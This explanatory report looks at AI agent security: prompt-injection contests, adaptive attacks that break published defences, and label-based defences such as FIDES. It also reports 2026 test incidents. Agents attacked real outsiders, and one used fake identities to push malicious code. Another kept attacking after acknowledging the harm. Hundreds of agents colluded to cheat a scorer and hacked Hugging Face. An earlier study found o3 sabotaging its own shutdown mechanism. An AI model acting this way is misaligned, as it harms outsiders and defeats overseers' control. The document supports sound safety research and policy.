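Much of the public evidence on the search comes from a contest that CAISI and UK AISI helped to analyse. Gray Swan ran it over three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both institutes.

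Gray Swan built 41 scenarios with the British institute and several developers. In 18, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or healthcare, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario specified the user's task, where the attacker could write, and the harmful action. In one, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The published rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round.

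To succeed, most attacks had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final message. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the message. The concealment requirement, which AgentDojo lacks, is realistic because few people read the long log of an agent's steps.

Participants hijacked every model. Their success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 4.8% against Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools, at 4.8% on average, compared with 3.1% for agents that worked through a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

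Participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5, and in every scenario they tried against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. Successes came at a fairly steady pace throughout the contest, even against the strongest models. If each model had only a few weaknesses, the pace should have slowed as participants used them up, although reusing a good method with small changes would have kept the pace steady.

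### Strong models, weak models and borrowed attacks

More capable models tended to be harder to hijack, but the link was weak. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. With so few models, a correlation that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.3). Differences in ability would account for about a tenth of the variation in success rates, and UK AISI found the same in its 2025 comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

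The researchers conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance to hijacking more than its raw ability does, which supports the case for training. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5, so developers evidently have a lot of room to improve. Google seems to have made some progress. When the researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

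The reruns also showed that attacks transfer mostly from models that are harder to hijack to models that are easier. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Training seems to block the simpler attacks but leave weaknesses that many models share. An attacker who beats the best model may therefore be able to hijack weaker ones with little extra work. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and a few people may have written most of them.

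One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a reason to add defences outside the model, because retraining one model at a time would not remove a weakness that so many models share.

### Why 0.5% is not the chance of harm

A success rate from a contest depends on who took part and what they tried. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 counts all failed attempts, including those by beginners. The 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the rate mainly reflects their habits. If they had thought longer between attempts, the rate might have been higher for the same model.

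A criminal would send only attacks that had already worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. If a thousand companies used the same assistant in the same way, a criminal with an email that hijacks it half the time could expect to hijack about 500 of them, whereas a success rate of 0.5% would suggest five. Real companies differ more than this, which would lower the number.

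The contest also missed some harm because it counted an attack only if the model's final message concealed it, though telling a user that her files went to a stranger doesn't get them back. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, but its final message often revealed the attack.

Other features of the contest made hijacking easier than it would be in real life. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. Most models ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may help them resist, as it seemed to in Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, and warn against treating them as measures of security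 in use. The term "upper bound" is too strong, because more skilled attackers might have succeeded more often.

The chance of harm also depends on how many planted messages reach the agent, what it has permission to do, and whether anyone notices in time. A company that handles thousands of outside messages a day may suffer more harm at an attack success rate of 0.5% than a company that nobody attacks would at 8.5%. The contest can still rank models under similar conditions, and CAISI recommends it as a guide for organisations choosing a model.

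Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. A newer three-week contest pays people to attack agents in the form companies deploy, with the surrounding software in place, so its results should be closer to the risk customers face.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

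Newly written attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% in the American evaluation of January 2025, but that model had no special defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 published defences would hold up better. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. Most of their inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

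The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated programs that attack in a loop. Each program proposes some attacks, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best attacks to write the next batch. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table gives an example of each kind of defence against prompt injection.

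| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to give it more weight | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on simulated attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

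AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time and missed nearly all of its weakness. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

This is strong evidence against the inventors' claims, but weaker evidence against training in general. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some filters, the filter's own confidence score. They say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. For supporters of training, the difficulty matters most, since a defence that forced criminals to spend a week on each attack would stop most of them. Nasr and colleagues also note that one kind of training has worked for image-recognition models. It keeps creating new attacks during training instead of using a fixed collection, though it protects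 only against the kinds of attack it creates.

A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found a smaller gap. On one small model, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. This gap is hard to interpret because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

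### The National Cyber Security Centre's view

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues there that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

Programmers can completely stop SQL injection, an older attack on website databases, by keeping commands and data apart. David C points out that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training, filters and markers are attempts to impose that separation on the model.

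He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary one, but he thinks the risk from a language model will always remain. Organisations should therefore reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, they may have to do the job without a language model.

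David C's main advice is to use safeguards that follow fixed rules and do not depend on a model's output. One such rule is that an agent reading someone's text should be able to do no more than that person could. While the manager's assistant reads an email from a stranger, it would lose access to her files, because the stranger has no access to them. He still recommends marking outside data and watching for failed attempts, but he warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

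His argument shows that training offers no guarantee against hijacking. It doesn't show that the remaining risk must be large, and he gives no figures for it. It also doesn't show that an agent bound by fixed rules would be useful enough to be worth having.

### How a system can keep commands apart from data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that follows this advice, and measured its drawbacks in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels every piece of data and checks the labels before the agent acts.

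One label records whether the data is trusted. Anything the agent derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Suppose the office manager asks her assistant to summarise the morning's emails and send the summary to her deputy. FIDES would handle the request like this:

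1. The software labels her request as trusted and passes it to the main model, which plans the work.
2. The main model calls the tool that reads emails. The software labels their contents as untrusted, stores them, and gives the main model only a placeholder such as "email 1".
3. The main model asks a second model to summarise what is behind the placeholders. The second model reads the emails but has no tools. The software stores its summary as untrusted text behind another placeholder.
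4. The main model calls the tool that sends messages, naming the deputy as the recipient and the placeholder as the text.
5. The software checks the labels. The decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from the manager's request, so it replaces the placeholder with the summary and sends the message.

An attacker's email can't change the recipient or add a second message, because the model that plans the work never receives the email. It can still make the second model spoil the summary, for example by leaving it blank. FIDES therefore stops attackers from hijacking the assistant's actions but doesn't stop every kind of prompt injection. Better training would help by making the second model harder to mislead.

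Some tasks depend on what an email says. For example, the manager may want a calendar entry only if somebody has asked for a meeting. FIDES can have the second model check the email and restrict its answer to yes or no. An attacker might cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions to the main model. If the main model opens the email itself, the software treats everything that model does next as untrusted and blocks actions with serious consequences.

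### Security and its cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's strongest attacks. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its checks switched off, and never with them switched on.

FIDES's record of zero successful attacks depends on some favourable conditions. AgentDojo's scoring program counted three successes, which the researchers dismissed after examining them. The researchers also labelled as untrusted every type of data that AgentDojo's attackers use, whereas a company would have to work out where attacks might appear. And the attack was fixed, not written to beat FIDES. But clever wording alone should not help an attacker much, because the software checks the labels and ignores the text. An attacker would more likely look for a wrong label or a rule that permits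 too much.

As the researchers acknowledge, the formal guarantee also has a gap because FIDES controls where data goes but not what outsiders can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an assistant books a taxi to a law firm only when a confidential email confirms a merger, the taxi company may learn something about the merger without reading the email.

The table shows how many user tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

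| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent completed about 82% of tasks and FIDES about 52%, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment. Adding the checks to an ordinary agent usually reduced completion even more, because they blocked every important action once the agent had read one untrusted email.

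Some of these failures are deliberate. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES refuses because this is what an attacker would want the agent to do. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the placeholders or opened data it didn't need. A better model reduces these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Hiding data from an agent can also lead it to guess. In one banking task, the user wanted her password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent could not read the transaction descriptions, so it treated one as suspicious because the amount was high and changed the password, which AgentDojo counted as a success.

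Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of design-based defences. An ordinary agent in AgentDojo acts without asking anyone, but many real products ask the user to approve important actions. A system with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. The researchers therefore count how many tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task, where a *k* of zero means the agent must finish without any.

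An improved version of FIDES gives the main model the rules in advance so that it can plan around them. With no approvals allowed, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email, so if a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves once instead of ten times. This saves time, but if the email contains a planted instruction, vouching for it gives the attacker's text the same authority as the user's own instructions.

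If an agent can move money or send out confidential files, it may be worth losing three tasks in ten to have rules that a stranger's email can't change. That loss probably isn't justified for an agent that sorts newsletters, where a well-trained model would be enough. Most office assistants fall between these two, and better measurements would make the most difference for them.

### The measurement that would decide the matter

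A test could settle most of this argument by measuring how often sustained, adaptive attacks succeed against a defended agent and how much less useful the defense makes it. The results would have to include the attackers' budget, the share of cases in which they succeeded at least once, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with and without the defense. They should also include the number of times the agent needed a person's approval.

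A model can look safe until the attacker has queried it enough times. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest query budget. The attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, so better models will also make better attackers. Training would be enough if resistance levelled off near 100% as the number of queries grew and the agent remained as useful as before.

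Usefulness matters because a defence can always become more secure by doing less. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several defences on newly generated attacks. CaMeL, which also separates planning from untrusted data, let through 2.5% of attacks but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, let through 7.5% and completed 90%. Many companies would choose PromptArmor on those figures. But every attack rate in the comparison is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks. The paper also did not adapt its attacks to each defence, and adapted attacks defeated the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

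Design-based defences have had few adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one test of Progent, a system that controls the agent from outside the model. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written specifically to beat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This was lower than the rate for ordinary attacks, so the test was not very demanding, and the paper calls the contrast with other defences "suggestive, not conclusive".

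The case for building systems around the model would be much stronger if systems like FIDES lost 3% of tasks instead of 30% and withstood skilled attackers who knew their rules. To compare them fairly with trained models, testers would have to give both the same tasks, attackers and budget. Nasr and colleagues had the attackers for such a test, but none of the 12 defences they tested separated the agent's plan from the data it reads.

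## Does the harm start with an attacker, with the agent, or among many agents?

FIDES and similar defences stop a stranger's text from steering an agent. They offer less protection when an agent does harm that nobody told it to do, like the assistant that used a guest's password. During 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI were testing acted against real organisations and people, although no user or attacker had asked them to. Officials had to reconsider which danger to study first.

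If harm mostly starts with attackers, public money should go to security tests like CAISI's hijacking evaluations. If it starts with the agent, the money should go first to research into why models exceed their instructions and how to detect it. If it arises among many agents, governments should pay for experiments on populations of agents, as the British grants did on a small scale. CAISI's request for information allowed responses on all three, though its priority questions left out multi-agent threats.

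### Agents as insiders

In *NIST RFI Response*, the Future of Life Institute's reply to CAISI, Mallah (2026) describes a "synthetic insider threat," in which an agent uses its legitimate access to pursue aims its owner never gave it. Security staff mostly look for people who break in or do something forbidden, an approach that would miss this threat.

If the office manager's AI assistant is allowed to read the whole shared drive, it could copy a few confidential files into its own notes every day without breaking any rule. Colleagues who socialise with a human employee might notice odd behaviour, but they have no such contact with the assistant. Mallah adds that the skills an agent uses to navigate a complicated organisation would also help it work out what the monitoring system detects.

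Red teamers who look for a single forbidden act will miss a pattern of permitted acts. Mallah therefore wants evaluators to watch agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions. He also wants organisations to treat an agent's steady build-up of passwords and data as a warning sign in itself.

His argument shows that such an agent could do harm, but not that agents tend to behave this way. As evidence he cites staged experiments, including one by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 trials. That behavior is much more limited than quietly working against an employer for months.

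Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put more weight on basic research in its own reply to CAISI, summarised in *NIST RFI* (2026). It asked for faster work on scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and for research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. It also asked for closer study of the areas where a loss of control would be most dangerous, such as AI research, defence and critical infrastructure.

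The two organisations differ over monitoring. Apollo Research considers it practical and potentially very valuable. Mallah accepts AI monitors only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive people may deceive another model too. He wants fixed rules outside the model to come first, and David C of the NCSC recommends the same against hijackers.

### The case for putting attackers first

Attackers exist and have reasons to attack, but researchers have not yet established how often agents go wrong without an attacker. Security testers can also find a specific flaw, have the developer fix it, and repeat the attack.

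For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product already in public use, and found two new flaws. At first they thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but when they combined them with agent hijacking, their attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where she had logged in. OpenAI then dealt with the flaws.

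A small team made a widely used product safer, which is a strong argument for funding security tests. But fixing two flaws did not remove the underlying weakness, and the NCSC doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection. The evidence on hijacking also comes largely from red teams and contests, not from counts of victims. Until mid-2026, the evidence on misbehaving agents also came largely from artificial tests.

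### The British institute's 122 runs

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems. AISI researchers were testing agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had made 122 runs on two ranges, and in 10 of those runs the agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

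Staff counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because it can reach everyone who later installs the software. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

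The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

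The institute had created unusual conditions. Its staff had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that normally block hacking), and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty setup made the task look impossible by the intended route, but other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

It is hard to believe that a government institute would disclose its own mistakes as a stunt to show off powerful products. Some commentators suspected that incidents like this were such stunts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

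AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and knew of no clear sign of it outside testing. But the case shows that an agent can attack outsiders without a hijacker or a malicious user. The test conditions were also closer to real use than they sound. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5, without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, to invited customers for defensive security work.

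Anthropic's own four incidents are weaker evidence of misaligned behaviour. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, again with the cyber safeguards off. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected. An agent that attacks a real company under those instructions may be mistaken rather than disobedient, at least until it finds evidence that the instructions are wrong. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case of similar severity.

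### Did Mythos 5 have reason to know better?

In the British test, Mythos 5's reasoning also described the maintainer as part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers, all at UK AISI, took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked the model whether going ahead would do harm.

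After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

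Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident itself. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs. These figures suggest that the fault is specific to Mythos 5.

UK AISI's larger experiment suggests a wider problem. The researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, again with the cyber classifiers off. Each scenario gave the agent a hacking challenge, a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fake.

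| Model | Tried to deliver an out-of-scope attack | Stated that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Six of the eight models, from two companies, tried it at least once. Even the low scores are not fully reassuring, because in the institute's replays of the July incident, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack after researchers added evidence that led the models, when asked, to say it would harm real people. Those replays started with an attack already under way, and these models were apparently more willing to continue an attack than to start one.

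The rates could be too high or too low. An agent that recognises a simulation may attack because nobody can get hurt, so the test would overstate the danger. This is the main doubt about Astra. The test would understate the danger if an agent behaved unusually well because it recognised that its own conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising the test. Apollo Research had asked NIST for work on this problem seven months earlier.

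### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

The institute had already published results in September from pre-release tests of Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. When the testers rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally completed an out-of-scope attack.

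Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2% figure may be too high for an agent under close supervision. The figure is more relevant to an agent that a company leaves to work alone overnight.

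OpenAI takes a more favourable view of Astra, which it found less prone than its predecessor to break security and safety rules across its alignment tests as a whole. The software security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that an OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol.

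Both findings can be right. Judging by the flagged cases, OpenAI's simulation resembled ordinary office and software work, while the British scenarios began after repeated failure at a hard hacking problem. Astra may behave better on average but worse under that kind of pressure. OpenAI's figure, about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, is the better guide to everyday use, although OpenAI produced it itself. If that rate held at a company whose agents perform 10,000 tasks a day, there would be about six serious flags a day.

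Some of those flagged actions, such as using a service's login details to read colleagues' messages, come fairly close to what Mallah's insider would do. The agents in the British incident did not come that close, because they acted on the public internet, where general traffic monitoring and a suspicious maintainer caught them. An agent that did nothing conspicuous would be much harder to find, so the lack of a confirmed case does not show that such agents are rare.

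### Hundreds of agents and one target

The July attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, learned from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from a hacking test called ExploitGym and run them in separate sandboxes. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on 8 July. About 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat.

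Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obviously obtained by cheating, so they began to study how to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recruited others to end their own runs early to gather information for the group. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so "scheming against their developers" poorly describes most of what happened.

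The case reveals little about agents that companies buy. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation, so their findings can't show whether the safeguards in a normal release would have blocked the attack. They also looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May. OpenAI published its own report, but the investigators did not check its claims.

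A sceptic could argue that these events don't show that governments should study populations of agents, because many copies of one model simply failed in the same way. Copies share their training, so if one cheats when a task looks impossible, the others probably will too. Mallah calls this correlated failure, and it requires no contact between agents.

Correlated failure may explain why so many agents were willing to join the attack, but it doesn't explain how hundreds of them used the same method within hours. One agent devised a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and the others learned of it. If an agent working alone had a one in a thousand chance of finding such a method, then on average about one of 1,200 isolated agents would have succeeded. Because the agents could share what they found, about 700 took part. The true chance is unknown, but communication clearly made the attack larger.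 The agents also did not all behave alike, since about 500 of those on the board did not join.

Single-agent tests would have given some warning. A week before its own incident came to light, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But single-agent tests could not have revealed the recruitment or the division of labour.

The July case is therefore good evidence of multi-agent risk, with correlated failure as one of its causes. It is much weaker evidence for the wider systemic view, which concerns hospitals, banks and public offices that come to depend on AI. The July agents all worked for one company on similar tasks and cooperated, whereas the assistants in the clinic example have two thousand owners and never exchange messages.

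An experiment could separate the two causes by giving the same tasks to agents that can communicate, to agents that can't, and to mixtures of different models. METR and Redwood could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

Sharing between agents may not be limited to copies of one model. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI acknowledged in August that during outside testing, GPT-5.6 Sol had reused account access left behind by another agent. This seems likely to have happened in the British test, in which case the other agent probably ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5.

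### What changed by December 2026

UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It promised finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also audited past evaluation transcripts containing nearly four million messages, iTnews reports.

The institute's next major cyber test used some of these changes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in all 23 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the institute ran every test with the internet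 off. A setup error gave the models more access to the simulated network than the researchers had intended, which affected the results but put no outsiders at risk because the models had no internet access.

The test measured what an attacker might achieve with such a model, and the NCSC's response also focused on attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports its advice to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be connected, deal with weaknesses within hours and prepare to isolate compromised machines. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The models' safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. The advice would help against a criminal or a runaway agent, since it protects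 the target regardless of who or what started the attack.

OpenAI said in August that it would review how it handles testing by outside organisations. In September, according to its change log, it also revised Astra's system card to note that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. This qualification matters because Astra did well on several of the tests OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack.

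Anthropic analysed the British incident separately and shared findings with the institute. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". It also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. An earlier incident gives some reason to doubt that claim. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's own analysis, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in that incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. This supports Mallah's earlier warning against relying on AI monitors as the main protection.

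The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the root causes of the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. UK AISI has given METR its transcripts for an independent review. Such reviews still depend on what a company allows. OpenAI, for example, set narrow terms for the Hugging Face investigation.

Official accounts now agree that agents may cause harm without an attacker, so few officials could still argue that securing agents against outsiders is enough. UK AISI wrote in August that harm may come from agents exceeding their authority in research settings as well as from people who misuse them. Two months later, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on actions agents take without instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both now treat such actions as failures that should be investigated.

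There is no agreement on how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, or why. This is a good reason to fund containment and strict permissions first, because they restrict what an agent can do whether it has been hijacked or is misbehaving on its own. Research on misaligned behaviour still needs separate funding, since a permission system cannot show whether a model passed a safety test only because it recognised the test.

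Work on groups of agents has changed least. UK AISI's 100 scenarios test one agent at a time, and OpenAI's message-board test uses messages that its staff planted. Mallah wrote in March that research on detecting emergent coordination among agents was at an early stage and had no validated method. None of the published changes since the July attack would clearly provide such a method.
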